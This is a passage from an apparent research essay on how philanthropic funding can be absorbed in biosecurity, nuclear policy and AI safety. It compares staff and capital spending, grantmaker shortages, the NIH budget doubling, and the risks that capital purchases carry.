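The same list includes refuges, which are bunkers where some people would always live in quarantine. Teams would rotate in and out after extensive testing for pathogens, so part of humanity would be safe even if nobody detected a pandemic in time. Snyder-Beattie and Alley compared this to a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, which would offer almost the same protection at a much higher price. They guessed that a contractor could build a refuge for about $100 million to $300 million, but said they lacked the logistics expertise to investigate properly.

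Upkeep of a $200 million refuge could cost anywhere from $2 million to $32 million a year, based on spending at two high-containment laboratories. The one at Geelong in Australia would have cost 650 million to 700 million Australian dollars to replace in 2012, and its yearly maintenance and running costs were 6.8 million, about 1 percent of that. It also employed 60 full-time engineers. NBAF's $200 million a year is 16 percent of its construction cost, but that includes salaries and research. The refuge's residents might cost even more than its upkeep, because people would have to be paid to live underground for months.

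There is no public sign that anyone has finished a refuge of this kind. Supporters announced a shelter project and held a weekend meeting about it in 2022. More recent proposals are smaller. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as ~$10,000/person*, a 2024 post that links to Snyder-Beattie and Alley, includes only the cost of materials. At that price, $200 million would buy materials to protect 20,000 people from mirror bacteria, but not the labor to build the shelters or keep them supplied.

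Early detection has progressed further than refuges. The 2022 list included a team that would sequence samples from travelers for less than $50 million a year, and SecureBio and CDC now run parts of such a system. SecureBio could begin with a few samples and a rented sequencing machine, while a refuge is of little use until it is fully paid for and staffed. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suspected that the biggest constraint on their list would be a shortage of executives able to manage large projects. The lack of refuges fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that few donors thought refuges were worth the price.

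The two did not treat room for money as a reason to favor biosecurity. They thought AI might be 10 to 100 times as important from a long-term perspective, and they didn't think biosecurity should necessarily receive a much larger share of the resources for long-term risks.

### Biosecurity work that is mainly labor

Some of the most important work in biosecurity needs almost no equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a staff of four when Snyder-Beattie and Alley wrote their list, and no system for checking whether countries obeyed it. They proposed a team that would search publications, job advertisements and equipment sales for signs of forbidden research. A team of twenty analysts at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 1.4 percent of the yearly cost of the respirator stockpile.

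A shortage of people who know both biology and open-source investigation would soon limit the use of extra money, and money couldn't make governments accept inspections. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggested one exception, prizes for whistleblowers who reveal a secret weapons program. A prize fund could hold tens of millions of dollars with hardly any staff, but it would pay out only if someone came forward, and a few experienced investigators would still have to decide whether the claim was true.

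## Nuclear policy payrolls and the costly exceptions

Four nuclear policy organizations each spent about two-thirds of their money on staff, according to their accounts, and almost none of the rest seems to have gone to equipment or data. This partly supports the view that nuclear policy has little to buy except people's time, although the staff share is lower than "almost purely labor" suggests. A stockpile of respirators, by contrast, can use billions of dollars with a small staff.

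Three of the four organizations are in Washington and file American tax returns. Their figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) and from two Siviq pages that republish tax data, *Arms Control Association* and *Institute for Science and International Security*. The fourth, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), promotes the treaty that bans nuclear weapons and published preliminary figures in its *Annual Report 2025*.

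| Organization and year | Total spending | Staff share | Staff share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, to June 2024 | $1.82 million | 63% | 69% |
| Institute for Science and International Security, to June 2024 | $1.07 million | 66% | 86% |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024 | $1.49 million | 66% | 62% |
| ICAN, 2025 | 2.29 million Swiss francs | 63% | 78% |

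Travel costs less than the nature of the work suggests. The institute spent $50,096 on travel and meetings, or 5 percent of its budget, and the Arms Control Association spent $19,823 on travel, or 1 percent. The institute spent more than twice as much on insurance, $127,803, which is a lot for an organization with seven employees. If that was all health insurance for them, the share of its budget spent on staff would rise to 78 percent.

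Equipment hardly appears in these organizations' accounts. The Arms Control Association's equipment depreciated by $2,369 over the year, and ICAN's by 1,364 francs. The institute's equipment cost $38,483 and is fully depreciated. The institute's largest identifiable technical purchase was $19,845 of computer services, just under 2 percent of its spending.

These organizations have a nominal capital share of about a third, but most of that goes to rent, insurance, accountants, events and office costs, which can't replace an analyst. Only the share spent on equipment, computing and data, about 2 percent, can help them grow without hiring. At that share and an elasticity of substitution of 1, buying ten times as much would raise the institute's output by about 4 percent.

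### What the accounts leave out

The spending categories on tax returns, such as salaries, travel and office expenses, don't always separate labor from capital. A consultant's pay, for example, is spending on labor but appears under fees. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gave $175,000 in grants to other organizations, which may have spent the money on salaries. Excluding those grants, staff account for 75 percent of its spending.

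An organization's spending doesn't include work done by volunteers or by other groups' staff. The Center reported 50 volunteers alongside 15 employees. ICAN has 731 partner organizations in 113 countries, which pay the staff who do much of the campaigning. Donated data are also missing. The Institute for Science and International Security is best known for studying satellite images, but its return has no line for imagery. It may have paid for images under computer services or office expenses, or received them free.

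A bookkeeping change can also look like a change in how an organization works. According to ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*, pay made up 80 percent of the association's spending in the year to June 2021, 63 percent in the year to June 2024 and 39 percent a year later. Total spending fell by only 7 percent in that last year. The association may have lost staff, moved some work to contractors or started to report benefits separately. The totals don't show which of these happened, so the other shares in the table could also be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

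The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is much larger and harder to classify. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* reports that it spent $26.1 million in 2024, 36 percent of it on pay. That share excludes benefits and payroll taxes, but adding a quarter for them would raise it to only 45 percent. NTI's activities don't suggest that laboratories or heavy equipment account for the rest. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists 2025 spending of $3.6 million on nuclear policy, $3.2 million on the security of nuclear materials, $4.1 million on communications and public education, and $4.8 million on biological programs. Much of this work consists of meetings, studies and campaigns, often with partners.

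Many nuclear specialists work at universities or at large think tanks that cover all of foreign policy. Their employers' tax returns combine nuclear work with everything else, so any comparison like this one overrepresents small specialist organizations.

### Why equipment adds so little

An analyst who studies whether Iran could build a bomb needs documents, some technical training and people to argue with. A faster computer saves a few minutes. AI systems can now search and summarize the documents, which probably helps more. But a subscription costs little, and it doesn't make government officials more willing to talk to the analyst.

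Unofficial diplomacy depends even more on particular people. In 2025, NTI promoted "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country with nuclear weapons checks its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. NTI sent former senior American officials to New Delhi to meet more than 20 Indian experts and officials, held an online workshop with 20 Pakistanis, and helped run a second workshop in Beijing. In November, a Chinese government document on arms control included language about preventing unauthorized or accidental launches. NTI presents this as a sign of its progress, and it may be, but China could have had its own reasons for including that language.

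Suppose a workshop brings together 25 people at $4,000 each for flights and hotels, and two employees spend three months preparing it. Travel costs $100,000, and staff time, at $250,000 a year per employee, costs $125,000. Ten times the money could pay for ten workshops, but they would take ten times the preparation, and all of them would need the same few former officials. The Chinese participants also might not want to meet ten times a year.

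Advocacy has more to spend money on besides salaries. When some former officials from the first Trump administration called for a possible return to nuclear testing, NTI paid for a poll in Nevada, home of the American test site, and built a coalition of businesses, veterans and community groups. The state legislature then unanimously passed a resolution urging the federal government not to resume explosive tests. A campaign like this could add polls and television advertising without adding many specialists. Nuclear groups rarely do this on a large scale. The Arms Control Association, for example, spent $50 on advertising in one year. The reason may be that advertising is expensive and its effect on policy is hard to measure.

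### What extra money has bought

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation increased its spending by $306,000 in 2024, and 81 percent of the increase went to staff. The return doesn't show how much paid for new posts and how much for raises. The Center had net assets of $6.2 million at the end of the year, about four times its annual spending, though donors had restricted the use of $2.7 million. Another gift to an organization in that position may improve its financial security before it funds more work.

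The Institute for Science and International Security more than doubled its revenue in the year to June 2023, from $538,000 to $1.27 million. The next year its spending rose by $216,000, but its staff costs fell slightly, so none of the increase went to staff. Insurance and management fees together came to $201,000. If these were new costs, most of the increase went to administration rather than to tools that let its analysts do more.

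ICAN's staff costs fell by 277,000 francs in 2025, while its spending on programs and campaigning rose by 286,000 francs, or 83 percent. The year included a week of events in New York around a meeting of the treaty's members. More than 1,000 people took part in over 100 events, and a forum for campaigners drew over 350 people from 38 countries. ICAN can therefore spend some more money on events without adding staff at headquarters, as long as partner organizations have people to send.

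NTI offers the best evidence of how quickly a nuclear organization can use a large increase in funding. Between 2017 and 2019 it took in $112 million and spent $59 million. Its yearly spending rose 65 percent, from $14.9 million to $24.6 million, and pay made up 28 percent of the increase. Over the next three years, it spent $23 million more than it received. Some of the gifts were probably meant to last several years, so the delay doesn't prove that NTI struggled to spend them.

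Long funding commitments are more useful than they look. In 2011 the Hewlett Foundation gave the Institute for Science and International Security $165,000 over two years for general support, because other foundations were cutting back. The aim was stability and flexibility, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Science and International Security*. The grant was worth about 13 percent of the institute's spending each year. It may not have added any analysts, but expertise that takes decades to acquire is lost if a group's best people leave whenever a grant ends.

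A donor can go further and endow a post. If an endowment pays out 4 percent a year, a post that costs $250,000 a year needs $6.25 million, and 40 such posts would need $250 million. A field that spends only on labor can therefore take in a lot of money, but most of it would stay invested for decades. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how urgent the donor thinks the problem is and whether 40 suitable people exist.

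### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

The best-known exception began in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American university scientists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometers from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Private donors covered the cost, which was in the low millions of dollars.

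An underground nuclear explosion sends out waves much as an earthquake does. To tell small explosions from earthquakes and background noise, seismologists need to know how well the local rock carries those waves. Measurements from the stations showed that the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan carried high-frequency waves very well, which suggested that instruments inside the country could detect smaller tests than skeptics of a test ban had claimed. The project also showed that the Soviet government would admit foreign monitors to a closed region, which many in Washington had doubted.

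Extra policy analysts could not have produced those recordings, and neither could extra seismometers without Soviet permission, which the scientists got through personal contacts and good timing. The Soviet Union had paused its tests when the project began. After it resumed them in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. In the late 1980s, a university consortium with US government funding took over the seismic cooperation.

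A good seismometer and recorder now cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a foundation could easily pay for a dozen. Thousands of stations around the world already share their data freely, and university seismologists use it to study suspected nuclear tests within hours. Getting instruments close to a site that a government wants to hide is still the hard part.

### A $50 million pledge for nuclear fuel

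The largest exception is a reserve of uranium fuel under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. In 2006, NTI pledged $50 million toward it, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The reserve was meant to supply countries if a political dispute cut off their normal source of fuel, so that they would be less tempted to build their own enrichment plants. The technology that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs.

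The pledge was conditional on governments adding $100 million and the IAEA approving the reserve. The United States gave almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million, with smaller sums from the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010. Kazakhstan agreed to host the reserve, the storage building opened in 2017, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor.

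Buffett's gift was more than twice what NTI spent on all its work in 2025 and nearly twice the philanthropic total for nuclear issues in 2021. It paid for a third of a reserve that a modest staff can run. In that sense, nuclear policy used a very large gift without hiring more researchers, although the same money would have paid for 200 of them for a year at $250,000 each.

The fuel reserve took 13 years to go from pledge to delivery, though, mostly because of diplomacy, legal agreements and the search for a host. More money would have shortened this very little. The benefit is also hard to measure. No country is known to have drawn on the reserve, which could mean that it works as a reassurance or that the commercial market rarely fails. A country that wants enrichment for military reasons wouldn't give it up for a promise of fuel.

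### Satellite images

Until about 2000, governments had a near-monopoly on sharp satellite images, but companies now sell them to anyone. The Institute for Science and International Security published images of Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in December 2002, months after an Iranian opposition group drew attention to them. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used images from the company Planet to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found a second silo field within weeks.

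Imagery could change a small nuclear policy group's budget more than any other purchase. Suppose a new image costs $20 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 100 square kilometers, or $2,000 an image. The next table shows the cost of watching 20 sites if an analyst spends two hours on each image and works 1,750 hours a year for $250,000.

| How often | Images a year | Cost of images | Cost of analysis |
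|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 240 | $480,000 | $69,000 |
| Every week | 1,040 | $2.1 million | $297,000 |

At those prices, weekly images would cost about twice the institute's budget and require little more than one analyst. The capital share would be 88 percent, higher than in the safety fellowships with the largest computing budgets. But few analysts would buy this many images. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free ones every few days. These show nothing smaller than about 10 meters, but that is enough to notice a new road or building. An analyst can check the free images first and pay for a sharp one only when something changes.

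The discovery of the Chinese silos also suggests that knowledge is scarcer than images. Anyone could buy images of the desert, but someone had to guess where silos might be and recognize the shelters that covered them. Automatic detection will make the search cheaper, and money for imagery and software would help with that. But the need for someone to judge whether a new tunnel is for missiles, centrifuges or a mine would soon limit what that money could do.

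### Simulating the effects of a nuclear war

Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Researchers estimate how much soot a war would produce, simulate the cooling with a climate model, then estimate the loss of food with crop models. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through starvation in countries that no bomb had hit.

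Coefficient Giving gave Rutgers University about $3 million in 2017 for three years of this kind of modeling. Computing was probably a small part of the cost. A project that simulates 20 scenarios for 15 years each needs 300 simulated years. Each simulated year might take 1,000 to 20,000 processor-core hours, depending on the detail of the model. At 5 cents an hour, the total is $15,000 to $300,000, or 0.5 to 10 percent of a grant that size. Academic researchers also often get free time on government supercomputers.

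More computing would allow finer detail and more repetitions, but it wouldn't settle the main dispute, over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a group at the US government's Los Alamos laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high, so the cooling would be far milder. The amount depends on how much fuel a modern city contains and how its fires behave. A funder who wants to narrow the range of estimates should probably pay for fire scientists, surveys of buildings and burn experiments before paying for another thousand runs of the climate model.

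### Monitoring and guarding at government scale

Governments have built a much larger version of the 1986 seismic project. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of them are finished. Seismometers detect underground explosions, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, and other sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Some stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. NTI reports that the organization running the network has found no explosive test by any other country this century.

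It costs about $130 million a year, almost five times the philanthropic total for nuclear issues in 2021. A large donor could afford that, but the treaty can't enter into force until nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, ratify it. Until then, inspectors can't demand to visit a suspicious site.

Securing nuclear material costs even more. The US Department of Energy alone spends more than $2 billion a year on nuclear nonproliferation, over 70 times the 2021 philanthropic total. The money pays for guards and sensors, for converting research reactors to safer fuel, and for removing uranium and plutonium from vulnerable sites. In 1994, American teams flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of the Kazakh plant that now hosts the fuel bank. According to NTI's *New Interactive Budget Database Demystifies Threat Reduction Budgets*, American spending of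 this kind, which also covers chemical and biological threats abroad, has been divided among the State, Defense and Energy departments since 1992.

Private money has occasionally filled a gap in government funding. In 2002 the Vinča Institute near Belgrade held 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two bombs. The Yugoslav government would give up the uranium in return for help with its old reactor waste, but the US government lacked the authority to pay for that cleanup. NTI promised $5 million. This small sum allowed governments to move the uranium to Russia under armed guard, which only they could do.

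| Work | What private money can pay for | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|
| Test monitoring | Seismometers, university scientists, analysis of open data | Access near test sites, inspections under a treaty |
| Fuel reserve | Part of the fuel and start-up costs | A host country, approval by the IAEA's board |
| Satellite imagery | Images, software and analysts | Classified images, licenses for the companies' satellites |
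| War modeling | Climate, crop and fire research | Secret data on weapons and targets |
| Material security | Studies, training, payments that fill a gap | Ownership, transport and armed protection |

The field as a whole is not "almost purely labor", because governments spend billions of dollars on equipment, buildings and the handling of dangerous material. The phrase fits privately funded policy work much better, although payroll is nearer two-thirds of that budget than all of it. Even Buffett's $50 million, spread over the 20 years since the pledge, comes to $2.5 million a year, or 9 percent of the 2021 philanthropic total. Private donors could put a larger share of their money into purchases by buying more imagery and funding a few large items like the fuel bank, but the large items would require a government willing to act and people able to negotiate with it.

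## Limits that remain when equipment is for sale

Large purchases in AI safety and biosecurity also depend on a few skilled people. A computing cluster needs an engineer, and a sequencing laboratory needs technicians who can prepare samples and notice when a result looks wrong. This limit is tightest in biosecurity, where the people who run a high-containment laboratory can outnumber its scientists. SecureBio could use money for supplies to get results quickly only because its laboratory had idle capacity.

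American universities make it harder to keep people who can run large equipment. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) explains that graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) do most biomedical research. Laboratories employ few permanent staff scientists, partly because they cost more. The paper calls for more of them, to manage large equipment and train newcomers. A donor who buys a machine could pay for a permanent operator in the same grant.

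In AI safety, it is harder to find people who can decide which experiments to run and check the results when research agents run them. In both AI safety and biosecurity, Coefficient Giving finds more promising projects than people to work on them. It now looks for founders itself, particularly among staff at AI companies. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation, but persuading the mathematicians will presumably take longer.

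Research leaders are scarce as well. If one leader can supervise five people, 50 new researchers need ten more leaders, however many chips a donor provides. An organization that promotes its best researchers to fill those posts loses much of their research time.

### Too few people to judge proposals

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. Muehlhauser was advertising these jobs, so the figures deserve some caution. But 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money for AI safety might take years to reach projects.

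Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the next several years. If they spent $5 billion a year and each grantmaker directed $30 million to $100 million of it, they would need 50 to 167 grantmakers. A commenter on his post estimates that there are about 50 in the world, or perhaps a few more. Hiring more grantmakers could also attract donors. Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, argues in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders give more readily when someone can find and vet good projects for them.

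Spending on capital eases this shortage because one decision can move a lot of money. A grantmaker can add $20 million to a good laboratory's computing budget after studying one plan, while spending the same sum in grants of $500,000 means choosing 40 projects and rejecting many more. Nuclear policy depends on such small grants. Spending four hours on each of the nearly 500 applications to Carnegie's consortium would take one person more than a working year and cost about 5 percent of the $5.44 million awarded. A grantmaker who costs $250,000 and directs $30 million costs less than 1 percent of what they direct. The shortage therefore holds back the most money in AI safety, but judging proposals costs more per dollar awarded in nuclear policy.

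Biosecurity has a similar problem. Coefficient Giving closed its call for biosecurity proposals in May 2026 without setting a date for another. It still accepts ideas but warns that it will not answer all of them.

More grantmakers would not help much if there were few good projects to fund. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving has since greatly increased its AI safety commitments, so the supply of projects has probably grown. Grantmakers also help create some of these projects. Muehlhauser describes how they identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start the organization, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted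 than judging an application.

Critics reply that funders cause part of the shortage. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post names five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could put an extra $10 million to good use. The commenter has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people who know the field to distribute millions of dollars over a month or two. The commenter argues that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. Other commenters suggest less thorough investigations, or complain that organizations advertise a desperate shortage of people and then reject qualified applicants.

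Muehlhauser answers that a good organization may lack money because it wants funders other than Coefficient Giving, because its extra spending falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because it is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. The first and third reasons partly support the critics. An organization that wants a second large funder has few to choose from, and when one funder dominates, waiting for its reviews delays much of the field. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues against such dominance, though it acknowledges that AI safety has other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy.

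Coefficient Giving has already accepted some of this criticism in practice by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Temporary reviewers could quickly judge renewals and larger budgets for well-known groups, so the critics are most convincing there. Their case is weaker for new organizations, because a reviewer who leaves after two months can't find a founder and help with the first year's hiring.

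### How fast organizations can grow

Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving considers money received today worth more than money received in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) adds that new people need time to orient themselves before they do useful work.

By the estimates given earlier, the number of people in AI safety grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, it would take more than five years to grow sixfold, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course to do so in two. Some of the money will pay for computing or for work in later years, so the difference doesn't prove that it will be wasted. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker also thinks the staff estimates are too low. But at the current rate, the field can't spend the extra money on people alone.

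Time is a tighter limit where the work requires long experience or special buildings. A software engineer may become useful to an AI safety team within months, but a nuclear negotiator needs many years to build contacts, and a high-containment laboratory can take well over a decade to plan, build and approve.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Medical research is the best-studied case of funding that grew fast and then suddenly stopped growing. Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the increase at 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress then nearly froze the budget, which had lost 10.9 percent of its real value by 2007.

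Universities had built for further growth. Their research space grew by 11 percent between 2001 and 2003, according to Inside Higher Ed, compared with an average of about 4 percent every two years since 1988. The economist Paula Stephan, whom Harris interviewed for NPR, compares a modern research university to a shopping mall in which scientists pay rent out of their grants. The University of Virginia doubled its biomedical laboratory space by adding two buildings meant to hold 700 more scientists and technicians. Its scientists then struggled to win grants, and it lost more than 300 research jobs. Its new facilities for small animals and dangerous germs got little use.

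The universities carried most of the risk. According to NCSES, a federal statistics agency, they generally pay for new research space from their own funds, gifts and debt. The government lets them recover some of the debt payments through overhead on research grants, but only if their scientists keep winning grants.

Other researchers dispute that the country as a whole built too much. *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares laboratory space with inflation-adjusted NIH funding. Universities had almost 7,000 square feet per million dollars in the early 1990s, 4,300 in 2003 and 5,700 in 2011. Relative to funding, space was still scarcer in 2011 than before the doubling. The argument depends on the early ratio having been about right, and its three authors worked at universities that benefit from the overhead payments.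 The paper accepts that some universities may have overbuilt, as Virginia seems to have done.

#### Careers after the growth stopped

Young researchers bore much of the cost. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a model that economists normally use for investment in machines. The number of people a field has to recruit each year is

growth in researchers + δ × existing researchers

where δ is the fraction who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 10 percent leave annually. To double in five years by adding 200 researchers a year, it has to recruit 300 people in the first year and 380 in the fifth. When growth stops, it needs only 200 recruits a year. Almost half the openings disappear, even if nobody cuts the budget. If the field doubled over ten years instead, openings would fall by less than a third at the end, from 290 to 200.

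Fast growth also disrupts existing work. If disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories added in a year, adding ten in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding two a year for five years.

In the real case, the inflation-adjusted budget shrank while scientists submitted more proposals. The success rate for new proposals to the main NIH grant program fell from 24 percent in 2003 to 16 percent in 2006. While the budget was doubling, the number of postdocs had risen quickly, but the number of scientists running their own laboratories had barely changed. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* notes that many of the new postdocs came from abroad to fill temporary posts. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) found that the extra funding kept people in postdoc positions longer.

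Some researchers did better. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools employed 48 percent more faculty with doctorates in 2004 than in 1993. Industry also hired many former postdocs, so leaving a university didn't necessarily mean leaving research.

#### What the money did for science

The evidence on output is mixed. American biomedical publications kept rising steadily, with no clear acceleration. *The Impact of National Institutes of Health Funding on U.S. Cardiovascular Disease Research* (Lyubarova, Itagaki and Itagaki, 2009) found that the number of NIH-funded papers on heart research grew each year by about 11 percent of its 1996 level. The total number of American papers in the field grew almost as fast, so this is weak evidence that doubling the NIH budget increased output.

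*Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant with similar scientists who had not, both before the NIH budget doubled and near the end of the doubling. As funding grew, winners published 14 percent fewer papers over the next five years, and those papers received 16 percent fewer citations. The decline was largest among the most capable scientists, who seem to have chosen safer projects when money became easier to get. This is a working paper, and its results depend on how well it matched the two groups. Hur and colleagues found no significant change in publications per postdoc, but the number of postdocs grew, so their total output could still have risen.

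Counting papers may also miss benefits that take decades to appear. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, describes a study of the lowest-rated 40 percent of NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2007. Patents on 14 later drugs directly acknowledge support from those grants, and more than half of the drugs studied have patents that cite research the grants funded. This is good evidence that ordinary grants were useful, but the study doesn't test whether a rapid increase in funding was a good way to provide them. Sampat, who worked on the study, still judges the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" in *Doubling Down* (2023).

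#### How far the comparison carries

The NIH budget grew by about 15 percent a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are growing by more than 140 percent a year. If fast funding growth causes the damage, the risk is greater for AI safety than it was for medical research. But the field started from a much smaller base, and most of its researchers could find other work in software if funding fell. Foundations can also save money for later, while the NIH faced pressure to spend each year's budget on time.

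The comparison fits biosecurity laboratories best, because they need the same kinds of buildings and many of the same scientists. It fits AI safety's rented computing poorly, because there would be no empty buildings to maintain. It applies to researchers in all three fields. Five years of generous fellowships can train more researchers than there is later money to employ, and a former nuclear analyst may have more trouble than a programmer finding other work that uses their skills.

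### When a donor's income falls

A donor whose wealth is mainly shares in AI companies could lose much of it in a year. The harm would depend partly on what the donor's earlier gifts had paid for.

| Purchase | How the donor can stop paying | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rented by the month | End the contract within a month | Results and code |
| Chips | Switch them off or sell them | Equipment that loses most of its value within years |
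| Laboratory | Find another funder or tenant | A building that can last decades but needs upkeep |
| Respirator stockpile | Stop replacing old stock, but keep paying for storage | Protection until the respirators expire |
| Researchers | Let their contracts end | Skills that the field may lose |

Donors pay more for the freedom to stop early. If a three-year computing contract is 30 percent cheaper per hour than a monthly one, its full price equals about 25 months at the monthly rate. A donor who may have to stop within two years is therefore better off paying the monthly rate, unless the laboratory could resell its unused hours. Buying chips is riskier. If their resale value fell by a third each year, $10 million of chips would sell for about $3 million after three years.

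A laboratory costs far more than its purchase price. A $30 million building that costs $3 million a year to run would need another $90 million over 30 years. A donor with an uncertain income should find someone to pay the running costs before construction starts, or rent space at first. Respirators carry less risk for such a donor, because a stockpile can protect people for years after the last purchase.

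Grantees can prepare for a fall in income too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* suggests that research grants include extra money for universities to save and use to support researchers when growth slows. If a donor gave $10 million a year for five years and the grantee saved a tenth of it, the $5 million saved would cover almost seven months of its $9 million yearly spending. That would give the grantee time to look for another funder, but the savings could not replace one permanently.

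Computing is also easy to cancel, which makes it tempting to cut. If researchers can do little without it, a donor who ends the computing contract but keeps paying their salaries saves money in the short term and wastes much of the remaining spending. It may be better to keep a smaller team with enough chips.

### Harm that grows with capital spending

Some purchases could increase the danger they are meant to reduce. In AI safety, the main worry is that safety research also makes AI more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a difficult new test can help developers find weaknesses to fix. A research agent built for safety work could probably do capability research with few changes.

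In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, partly to influence its approach to safety, but it could not control what the organization became. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere.

One reply is that donors are too small to matter, since even together they could rent as many chips as OpenAI has for less than three weeks a year. This eases concern about the chips themselves more than about ideas, because a company can apply a published method to every chip it has. Another reply is that some dangers appear only in advanced models, so researchers have to work with those models. Anthropic's founders used this argument for building models close to the state of the art, and the company now sells some of the most capable models in the world. The argument is much stronger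 for testing existing models than for training new ones.

Funders can ask applicants how their results might speed up AI development and have someone outside the project check the answer. They can favor work that is less useful for AI development, such as detecting sabotage or securing models against theft. Researchers can restrict sensitive methods to people who need them, although this makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Experiments with dangerous models also need isolated computers and close monitoring, which the original budget should cover.

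In biosecurity, the danger comes mainly from laboratories that handle harmful pathogens. More laboratories mean more people with access and more chances of an accident. If each laboratory had a 0.1 percent chance of a serious release in any year, ten of them operating for 30 years would have a 26 percent chance of at least one. The real risk varies greatly with the pathogen and the quality of the laboratory, but it accumulates each year, so a building's long life matters for safety as well as for cost. Deliberate misuse is also possible. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

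Supporters of such research reply that some treatments can't be developed without live pathogens. That is a good reason to have some high-containment laboratories, but not to build one wherever a donor offers the money. Much of the research on masks and lamps doesn't need such laboratories. Where live pathogens are necessary, laboratories can vet staff, restrict access, invite outside inspections and let people report mistakes without fear of punishment. Editors and funders can also keep the most dangerous details out of published papers.

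Maintenance is also a safeguard. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory site at Pirbright and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from damaged drains. The organizations on the site had disagreed about who should pay to repair them.
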